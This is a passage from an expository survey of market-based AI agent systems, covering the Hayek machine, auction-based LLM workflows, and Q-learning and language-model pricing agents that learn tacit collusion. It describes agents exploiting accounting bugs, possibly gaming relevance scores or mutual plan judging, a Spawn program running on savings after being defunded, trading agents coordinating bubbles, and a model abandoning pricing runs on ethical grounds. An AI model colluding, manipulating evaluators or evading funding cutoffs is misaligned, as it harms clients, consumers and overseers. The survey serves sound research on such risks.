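The computer scientist Eric Baum used a market to train a learning system, which he named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* set out the basic idea that prices can become estimates of the future reward an agent's work will bring. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the fullest account of how the system works.

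Each agent in the Hayek machine is a small program with some money. The agents compete to own a simulated world, which has one owner at a time. In each auction, every agent runs on a copy of the current world, estimates what the result would be worth, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and then acts on the world. It keeps any reward its action earns and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

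Agents that become rich enough create altered copies of themselves, give them starting money and take a share of the copies' profits. Agents also pay a small tax for the computing they use. The system removes any agent whose money falls below the amount it started with.

A chain of three agents shows how payments pass credit back to earlier steps. Suppose a client pays 100 for a finished company report. Agent A collects the filings, B extracts the figures, and C writes the text. A buys the job from the client, B buys the partly finished job from A, and C buys it from B. At first each agent bids 1 because it has no estimate of what its work is worth.

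| Stage | Bids of A, B and C | Profit of A | Profit of B | Profit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Rivals compete with C | 1, 1, 95 | 0 | 94 | 5 |
| Rivals compete with B | 1, 90, 95 | 89 | 5 | 5 |
| Rivals compete with A | 85, 90, 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At first, only C earns anything, which attracts rivals that do the same work and bid more for the chance to do it. Their bids make B's work profitable, and competition for B's place then makes A's work profitable, without anyone having to tell A that its filings contributed to the final report.

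Under the same payments, agents that do damage lose money. If another agent bought the job from B for 96 and deleted the figures, the next bidders would pay little for what was left, and that agent would lose most of what it paid. This protection depends on bidders noticing the damage. Hayek agents could test their programs on the actual state of the world, whereas a buyer of a written report may not know that a figure is wrong.

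Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on Blocks World, a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. The system earned a reward only for a complete copy. Starting from random code, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem, with a division of labour that nobody had designed. Some cleared away wrongly placed blocks, about a thousand competed to add correct ones, and a few declared the job finished.

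The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved problems with at most eight blocks. But their system's 200-block result relied on a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without that function, the system reached about 50 blocks and a neural network reached four. The system also learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube before it stopped improving. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reported that an earlier version could solve block problems of any size, though it received rewards for partial progress.

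### What happened when the rules were broken

Baum and Durdanovic attribute these results to three rules, which they draw partly from Miller and Drexler. The rules are that everything has an agent as its owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and no payment between agents creates or destroys money. Under these rules, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

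They broke the rule on money deliberately in some runs and through bugs in their code in others. Each time, the agents soon found a way to exploit the new source of money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. For example, if every newcomer arrived with 100 units of newly created money, an agent could survive by selling worthless positions to newcomers. Conversely, when the tax on computing was too high, money drained away and only essentially random agents remained.

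Baum and Durdanovic weakened property rights by choosing each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. Under the normal rules, an owner that values the world at 95 can keep it by bidding 95, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Under the random rule, a rival that bids 5 has a 5% chance of taking the world for 5. The system never got beyond six blocks under this rule, even with the counting function.

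These are the clearest results on exploitation from any of the early software economies. The agents that exploited the money bugs were short programs produced by random mutation, with no plan to cheat or understanding of the accounts. A capable language-model agent could look for such errors deliberately. The results support Miller and Drexler's emphasis on money that participants cannot create, and show how completely a market's good behaviour can depend on correct accounting.

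### Making truthful bids add up to a good policy

The Hayek machine worked in experiments, but nobody had proved that agents bidding for their own profit would lead the whole system to the best actions. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* using a Vickrey auction, the same sealed-bid, second-price auction that Spawn used. In a single auction of this type, bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

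In a chain of auctions, what the item is worth depends on later bids. The winner's profit is

profit = immediate reward + γ × highest bid in the next auction − second-highest bid in this auction

where γ is the discount factor. The formula reveals a problem, because a seller receives the buyer's full bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest bid. If a buyer bids 1,000 for a job and the next bid is 40, the buyer pays 40 but the seller gets 1,000. The missing 960 has to come from somewhere, and earlier agents will now pay far too much for the chance to sell to this buyer. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

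Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent at least one exact copy. The copies value a job equally, so if they bid truthfully, the highest and second-highest bids are the same and no money is created. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which every agent bids the total future reward that its action would bring if the best agents acted afterwards. Since the highest bidder acts, the whole system then follows the best possible policy.

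The theorem assumes that each agent cares only about its profit from the current auction. It also shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and bad ones may exist too. For example, if two agents without copies value a job at 1 and 2, the agent that values it at 1 can keep winning by bidding 100 while the other bids 0. The winner pays the other's bid of 0, and the better agent would have to pay 100 to take its place.

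Chang and colleagues tested the idea on small problems. In one, agents had to move right along a chain of six positions to earn a reward of 0.8 at the end. Systems without copies failed to find the best policy. The most successful version had copies and paid sellers the second-highest bid, which conserved money while the copies were still learning and bidding slightly differently. In a navigation task, the market adapted faster than a single learner when the rewards for two goals were swapped.

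Chang and colleagues state that "the society of agents is itself an agent", and their proof shows how selfish, narrow components can together pursue one reward as well as an ideal single agent could. This counts against the hope that a market will avoid behaving like a unified agent. If the reward leaves out something people care about, a well-designed market will optimize the flawed reward too. The system still lacks some of the worrying features of a unified agent, since the designers supply the reward and no component has to plan for the whole.

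Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose a wider version in which agents own separate parts of the world instead of taking turns to own all of it. A parsing service could own one table while another service worked on a different one. They also suggest that markets could help with alignment, because anyone who wants to change part of the system can add a trader that profits if the change is beneficial. But the trader profits only if the change raises the measured reward, so a service that learned to deceive the client might also profit. They report no experiments and acknowledge that searching through many simple agents is less efficient than ordinary neural-network training.

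### Auctions among language models

Researchers have revived these designs with language models because each model can do useful work before the market starts. In 2026, *Economy of Minds* rebuilt the Hayek machine from copies of one language model with different instructions, each with its own bid and wealth. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, from Google DeepMind, also has agents buy a job, work on it and resell it, but a small network attached to each agent learns how much to bid.

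The paper argues that real companies would not supply the exact copies of agents that Chang and colleagues needed. Competition between identical agents would leave them no profit, so no company would want to copy its own agent or let others do so. The Google DeepMind market therefore uses agents that are similar but not identical, and the winner pays its own bid.

Such a market can collapse if one step has only one buyer. In a translation test, the cheapest route from French to Korean ran through Spanish and English. When only one agent could buy the Spanish text, it offered almost nothing, so the French–Spanish translator could not cover its costs, and the failure spread backwards until the whole market stopped. With two slightly different agents for each translation, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents for each, all four methods did. Buyers that agreed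 to bid low could cause the same collapse, so collusion could raise the price a client pays or leave it without the service.

With enough competition, the market did well compared with a central controller, in which one model chooses every step. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total cost per task in US cents, including the cost of the model that assesses agents for the market.

| Task | Market of small models | Controller using the same small model | Controller using a larger model |
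|---|---|---|---|
| Researching news questions | 73.4% at 0.10 | 48.4% at 0.03 | 78.8% at 1.06 |
| Combining facts from two texts | 85.0% at 0.34 | 84.8% at 0.04 | 91.2% at 1.68 |

The gain on news questions depended heavily on how agents learned to bid. With another standard learning method, the market solved only 40%, fewer than the small controller. On the second task, the market only matched the small controller's accuracy and cost about eight times as much. However, it did so even though each agent that extracted facts saw only one of the ten texts, which gives some support to Drexler's proposal to limit what each component knows.

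Meta's *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* compared its auction of written plans with four existing systems for choosing a model. Its four agents differed in size, and the smallest did about 90% as well as the largest on the easiest tasks but only about 21% as well on the hardest. The auction solved 67.3% of research tasks and 61.1% of coding tasks, compared with 63.8% and 58.4% for the largest agent alone, and cut costs by 42% and 25%, respectively. None of the four existing systems beat the largest agent overall.

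These results seem to conflict with those of Fradkin and Krishnan, whose market solved fewer software tasks than a central planner in one run. They asked models to predict their own success, and the predictions were poor. The Google DeepMind agents instead learned values from past payments, and the whole group judged the plans of Meta's agents. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction in which model providers make their own predictions, but which is designed to tolerate errors in both those predictions and the evaluation of answers. It reports a better balance of cost and performance than central systems. An auction among language models can therefore work well if it does not depend on their predictions about themselves being accurate.

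### Few capable adversaries

None of these language-model trials included an agent trying to defeat the market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* leaves malicious bidding and collusion for future work. Its language models did not learn during the test, and the small bidding networks bid based only on the current transaction. An agent that could plan ahead might accept losses to drive out its rivals, then exploit its position as the only buyer.

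The parts that make the auctions accurate would also be obvious targets for manipulation. In the Google DeepMind market, a central model reads the work so far and scores how relevant each agent is to the next step. An agent could write its output to influence those scores. In Meta's auction, every agent helps to judge the plans, including its own, so a group of agents could give one another high marks. Losing agents can also revise their plans after seeing which earlier plans won. This improved accuracy in the tests, but an agent could also use it to learn what the judges reward and win with convincing plans that it could not carry out.

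Budgets limit some attacks. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposed making programs that move between computers pay for resources in scarce currency, so that an attacker could tie up only as much machine time as it could afford. Spawn also stopped programs that used more time than they had bought. But a budget does not control what a program does with the time it buys. Spawn relied on the workstations' own memory protection to keep programs from interfering with one another, much as Miller and Drexler relied on access limits.

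Spawn also provides a small test of whether people can stop a program by cutting off its money. Waldspurger and colleagues added a program with 70% of the total income, and within minutes it was taking over most of the machine time. They stopped its funding 700 seconds after the program started, but it used its savings to keep a large share of the machines for about another 200 seconds. A service with larger savings, or with other paying clients, could keep running much longer.

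## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents that price and trade

The pricebots of the 1990s kept falling into price wars because each planned only its next move. A reinforcement learning program can learn over many rounds how its rival tends to respond, and economists have repeatedly found that two such programs settle on high prices without communicating. Economists disagree about whether the programs have learned to deter price cuts with the threat of retaliation or have just stopped searching for more profitable prices.

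### The simulated market

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers offer slightly different products, each costing 1 to make. Customers can also buy nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 reflects how much customers value the products, the 0.25 how different they find them, and the final 1 represents buying nothing. Because the products differ, the more expensive seller keeps some customers. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

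| Prices of the two sellers | Buyers per 100 customers | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 47 and 47 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| 1.47 and 1.93 | 78 and 13 | 36.8 and 11.8 |
| 1.93 and 1.93 | 36 and 36 | 33.7 and 33.7 |

Each program uses Q-learning to choose among 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the last round and has a discount factor of 0.95. It sometimes chooses at random to learn about prices it does not currently favour. The chance of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly experimentation fades. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

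Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β. They ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached this point, taking from 400,000 to several million rounds. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations and was 0.85 in the main experiment. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the main experiment's sessions. In the others, they settled on different prices or moved through a short cycle.

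With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for retaliation to work, the profit gain fell to 0.16, little more than price rounding alone can produce. Programs without memory, which cannot retaliate, also priced almost competitively. This suggests that high prices depend on each seller's ability to respond to the other. But removing the memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, which makes learning much easier, so the memory test alone does not rule out that the high prices came from a failure to learn.

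### Punishment and forgiveness

Calvano and colleagues then tested directly for retaliation. Once a pair of programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single round, to the most profitable level for that round, and then let it follow its own strategy again. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions.

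Unlike the sellers in the basic repeated game, the programs never learned to retaliate forever. Calvano and colleagues think this is because both programs keep experimenting during training. One random price cut would have trapped a pair that retaliated forever in a permanent price war, so only pairs that could recover earned high profits. After a small forced cut, both programs' prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system drifting passively back to its resting point would not do this.

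### Turns, hidden prices and auction rules

The rules of the market affect how much programs collude. In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), sellers took turns setting prices. When the programs could choose from only a few prices, they learned collusive equilibria. With more prices available, they increasingly fell into uneven cycles that resembled the pricebots' price wars but stayed above the competitive level.

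Hiding what each seller does is not enough to prevent collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested programs that could not tell whether a rival or weak demand had caused a low market price. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude. They started price wars whether a rival or weak demand had lowered the price, as the theory of sellers with secret prices predicts. These wars were harshest at the start and then faded.

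What a program learns about prices it did *not* charge matters more. Suppose in the earlier game with 100 customers, both sellers charge 16 and earn 300 each. One program last tried 15 when its rival was charging 14, so it sold nothing and now rates 15 as worthless. Charging 15 would now earn it 500, but it will not learn this unless it tries 15 again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) let programs also work out what each untried price would have earned. This brought prices down to the competitive level when the programs ignored future profits.

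In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, whereas those Asker and colleagues studied explored mechanically. A program can explore mechanically by starting with a very high estimate for every price and moving to the next price each time one earns less than estimated. But mechanical exploration had also produced almost perfect collusion in one of Calvano and colleagues' own 2020 tests, so a very high profit gain can come from a badly designed learner.

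Auction rules have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs learned to keep their bids low when winners paid their own bids, but not when winners paid the second-highest bid. Suppose a slice of processor time is worth 10 to each of two programs, and one bids 2. If the winner pays its own bid, the other program does best by bidding 3, which keeps both bids low. If the winner pays the losing bid, any bid above 2 wins the slice for 2, so the other program loses nothing by bidding the full 10. The result supports Drexler and Miller's 1988 choice of a second-price auction.

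Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that auctions in which winners paid their own bids became more competitive when bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. Repeated-game theory implies that a client should instead tell each service only whether it has won, because information about rivals' bids helps patient sellers detect cheating. But that information also shows a simple learner how much it could gain by competing harder. A client would therefore need to know how its suppliers learn before deciding what to tell them.

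### Strategy or failure to learn?

Earlier experiments had already given reason to doubt that high prices show a learned strategy. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), Waltman and Kaymak had programs choose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raised prices. Programs with no memory or concern for the future, which cannot enforce an agreement, restricted it even more. Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly attribute what they call "seemingly collusive" outcomes to too little exploration.

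Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplified the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price, so that they could check every strategy. With a memory of one round, a program faces four situations and has 16 possible strategies. Three of these form an equilibrium when both sellers use them:

- Always charge the low price.
- Charge the high price until somebody charges the low one, then charge the low price forever.
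- Charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

The second and third strategies punish price cuts. In 1,000 simulations, 43% of pairs ended with both programs using one of these two, 4% always charged the low price, and 53% used combinations that were not equilibria. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that much of the high pricing occurred without an equilibrium that punishes price cuts.

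Den Boer and colleagues also show how a pair of sellers can pass the forced-cut test without having such an equilibrium. In their example, both sellers charge the low price only after a round in which seller 1 alone charged it. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut costs seller 1 money, so this looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But if seller 2 undercut, seller 1 would never respond, so seller 2 could earn 36.8 in every round instead of 33.7.

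Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, applied several such checks to the full market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and turned learning off before testing them. When they forced one program to cut its price for one round, the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its price in 94% of pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*. A seller has little reason to punish a rival for charging more, although a rule for deterring price cuts could in principle react to every departure from the usual price.

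The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it seemed. In 89% of the trained pairs, all 225 combinations of previous prices eventually led back to the same prices or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation. But a pair with this property will return to its usual prices after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random tables returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though much more slowly.

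Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best reply to each program's frozen strategy. By planning its whole sequence of prices, a seller could have increased its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that imperfect play lost sellers only 0.2% on average, and that about half of the pairs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let a seller change only one price at a time and kept the rest of its strategy fixed. They had also trained most of their pairs differently. In five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

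The program's reaction to a price cut therefore makes one simple cut unprofitable, but it would not restrain a rival that could predict the program's responses and plan around them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they learn to punish permanently. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and look for the kinds of exploration that produce genuine collusion.

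### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

The pricing programs typically take about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years at one round every five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues add that a program with a discount factor of 0.95 gives almost no weight to profits that far away. Profits after the first 165 rounds, or about 14 hours, make up less than a thousandth of its total discounted profit. During those first rounds, it chooses prices almost entirely at random, and its profits look high only because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive one.

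A discount factor very close to 1 would be more realistic for such short rounds, but in the version with two prices, the share of pairs that learned a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. Of the conditions for collusion, patience should in theory be the easiest for software to meet, but too much of it stops these programs from learning to collude.

Sellers might also choose better software. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours prices that have earned more and does not use rivals' past prices. The table gives a seller's profit gain, counting discounted profits from the first round with a discount factor of 0.9999.

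| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of software is itself a competitive game: each seller does better with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, although both would earn more if both stayed with Q-learning. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that both firms in the experiments also start at the same moment with identical settings, and suggests that real firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

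Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the slow learning but argued that the programs begin to raise prices long before they settle. They added that other learning methods can update many cells at once, that millions of rounds can pass within days or hours in financial markets, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. Den Boer and colleagues object that the simulation would have to include customers' demand, which a firm can learn only from real sales.

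Training in advance also leaves a program unprepared for new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and let them continue to learn, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test without letting the programs learn further. Average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both sellers charged those prices steadily, the profit gains would be about 0.86 and 0.22, so the two studies agree closely.

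High prices therefore depend on the history that two particular programs share, rather than on a skill that either could use against other rivals. A client could disrupt collusion by regularly changing which suppliers compete, but suppliers that keep learning would adapt. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) also found that programs that remembered only their own last price continued to collude with unfamiliar rivals. A smaller memory made their collusion more robust, which complicates Drexler's proposal to restrict what systems remember.

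### Economies that learned to specialise

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, describes a simulated world in which learning agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The agents differed in building skill. Without being told to, the less skilled ones learned to gather and sell materials, while the more skilled ones learned to buy materials and build houses.

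A second learning system set the tax rates and redistributed the revenue, aiming to maximise the product of equality and total output. Its policies scored 16% higher than the alternatives, including a well-known formula from tax theory. The agents also learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 of income and 10% above that, an agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The agents were only responding to reward and had no concept of tax avoidance, so the operator of a service market should expect even simple participants to find such gaps in its rules.

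In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that grew, exchanged and ate two kinds of fruit. The agents learned to barter at rates that changed with supply and demand as economics textbooks predict. Where one fruit was plentiful in one region and scarce in another, some agents began carrying it between them, acquiring it where its exchange value was low and trading it away where its value was high.

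These results support the hope that narrow agents can divide labour usefully through trade. But the designers had supplied much of the market. The fruit traders, for example, had built-in actions for making offers, and whether they came to trade depended on those actions, the rewards and the design of the agents. Neither study tested whether the agents would conspire against a client.

### Trading programs that hold back together

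*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value. A speculator who knows the asset is underpriced wants to buy it, but large purchases raise the price and reveal the information to others. The speculators earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, although each could gain by trading more than the rest. When reinforcement learning agents acted as the speculators, they traded cautiously and made collusive profits without communicating.

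They did so in two ways, depending on how much of the price movement came from noise, meaning trades unrelated to the asset's value. With little noise, an unusual price movement reveals that somebody has traded too much, and the programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves. With a lot of noise, they traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose cautious trading earns 15 on average and aggressive trading 20, and a program has estimated both correctly. If one unlucky aggressive trade then loses 80, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. The program now favors cautious trading, so it rarely makes the aggressive trades that would correct its estimate. A lucky aggressive trade does less lasting harm, because the program keeps trading aggressively and soon corrects its overestimate.

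Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to the European Central Bank, called the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The distinction helps reconcile the two sides of the pricing dispute, since both mechanisms can produce high profits in the same market under different conditions. Both also harm outsiders, because asset prices become less informative and other investors find it harder to trade without moving prices.

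In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji consider speculators that plan ahead. Their market includes trend followers, who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a mispriced asset but have limited funds. The speculators can buy together to start a bubble, wait for the trend followers to push the price higher, and then sell together. For example, they might buy at an average of 52 and sell at an average of 60 although the asset is worth 50 throughout. According to Goldstein, learning programs that plan this way learn to coordinate on such price paths.

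Because these programs plan, they are closer to the system Drexler imagined in 2019, which bets on a fall in share prices and then causes it. They only trade and do not attack power grids or manipulate the news. But whereas colluding sellers only keep a price high, these speculators work together through several stages of a plan, and people outside the group bear the losses.

### How Drexler's conditions fared

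Calvano and colleagues varied several of the conditions that Drexler expects to disrupt collusion. The table gives the average profit gain for each change.

| Drexler's condition | Change to the experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two equal sellers | 0.85 |
| More actors | Three sellers | 0.64 |
| More actors | Four sellers | 0.56 |
| More diverse actors | One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
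| Less predictable circumstances | Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Changing participants | One seller repeatedly leaves and returns | Below 0.60 |

Adding sellers reduced collusion, but by less than in most experiments with people, where collusion was rare with three sellers and almost never occurred with four. The reduction is partly due to the learning method, because going from two sellers to four enlarges each program's table from 3,375 cells to more than 750,000 while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the profit gain rose to about 0.75. These results are weak evidence about a market with hundreds of services.

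The programs still coordinated when their costs differed. They settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain, which lowered total profit. Differences in training history and learning method had much larger effects, as the tests with unfamiliar rivals and with Exp3 show. These results support Drexler's advice to use diverse systems, provided the systems differ in how they learn and not just in what they sell.

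Drexler also expects collusion to fail if one defector can ruin it. Collusion between the trained pairs usually survived a single price cut, such as an accidental defection. A persistent defector that planned its prices would have gained from undercutting, but the programs stopped exploring before they learned to do this. None of the pricing experiments varied communication or gave the programs explicit information about one another's circumstances, but they show that high prices can arise without either.

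All these programs are far simpler than current AI systems, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. The exact profit gains probably won't carry over, and even among Q-learners they depend heavily on details. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of permitted prices from 15 to 100, average prices fell to 24% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, equivalent to a steady profit gain of about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues had found a gain of 0.70 with 100 prices.

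The test methods are more likely to remain useful. Before using a pricing agent, a client could pair a frozen copy with unfamiliar rivals, force prices up as well as down, and estimate how much a better strategy would earn against it. The Q-learning programs needed thousands of rounds together to find a collusive price, but that offers little reassurance about language-model agents, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about prices and cartels and may recognise a collusive price when they first face an unfamiliar rival.

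## Pricing experiments with language-model agents

Two Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds together to settle on a high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language-model agents can reach a high price within 300 rounds. The experiments used Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

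### Two sellers and two prompts

Each round, an agent receives a prompt with its goal, its cost, the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. The prompt also includes the notes the agent wrote to itself in the previous round. It omits the demand formula and whether the rival is a program. The agent cannot send messages.

Fish and colleagues first had five models set prices as monopolists. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price every time, so the researchers used it for the main experiment. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs. Its stated reason in one was that its advice might help someone take advantage of consumers.

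Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts, both of which make long-run profit the top priority. The first adds a reminder not to do anything that undermines profitability, and the second adds that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the competitive level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55.

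The second prompt gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either prompt whether undercutting a competitor sells more, all of them said yes. The extra words seem to have changed what the agents focused on. A shopkeeper with no thought of collusion could easily have written either prompt. When two sellers competed using different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

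Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

### Fear of price wars

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. This is weak evidence, because the sentences are few and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Fish and colleagues therefore rewound their runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, while a sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other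 notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The competitive and monopoly prices differ by about 0.45, so each sentence moved the price by less than a tenth of that difference. Fish and colleagues therefore describe fear of price wars as one contributing factor.

The researchers also tested whether agents retaliate against price cuts. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. With the second prompt, it was about 0.002 lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but the punishment is very mild. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and each earns 32.7 per 100 customers. If one permanently cuts its price to 1.60, the first prompt's average response would eventually bring the other's price down to about 1.76, and the seller that cut would earn 34.7. Unless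 agents respond more sharply to large cuts than this average suggests, a cut would not start the price war they expect.

Newer models still charge high prices in this market. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI two months earlier. Its prices averaged 1.79, with a profit gain of about 0.43. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 before testing ways to regulate such agents. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices with another company's model too, although most runs with the second prompt did not reproduce the earlier high prices.

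### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's way. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that choose how much of two goods to produce, with the market then setting each good's price. Economists call this Cournot competition. For each good,

price = 100 − total quantity / 2

Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with a different good cheaper for each firm. If they compete, both firms make both goods, each good sells for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, falls to 67% of its competitive level.

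Six models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Many divided the goods, but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm became the only seller of one good, and consumer surplus fell to 73% of the competitive level. The firms never went back to a good they had given up, although doing so would have raised a firm's profit for that round from 1,800 to about 2,000.

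Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. The agents may also have stopped exploring, since each saw only the last 15 rounds and had no recent evidence of what the other good would earn. Some of the division is ordinary specialisation, because each firm kept the good it made more cheaply. But GPT-4.1 firms also divided the goods when their costs were 49 and 50, which leaves almost nothing to gain from specialising. Narrow AI services are supposed to specialise, so a client who found only one supplier for each task would struggle to tell an efficient division of labour from an agreement not to compete.

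### Sellers that differ

Drexler expects diversity among AI systems to disrupt collusion, but the competing sellers in these experiments almost always ran on the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of diversity in the same market, using an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each test had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

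Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. When one of them ignored the future, the average was 1.62. When both used 0.95 but one could not see its rival's past prices, it was 1.58. An agent paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable price with it, and the lower of their two final prices averaged between 1.51 and 1.58. When the agent was paired with a smaller model of 14 billion parameters, the two took more than twice as long to settle, and customers gained little because the price still averaged 1.78.

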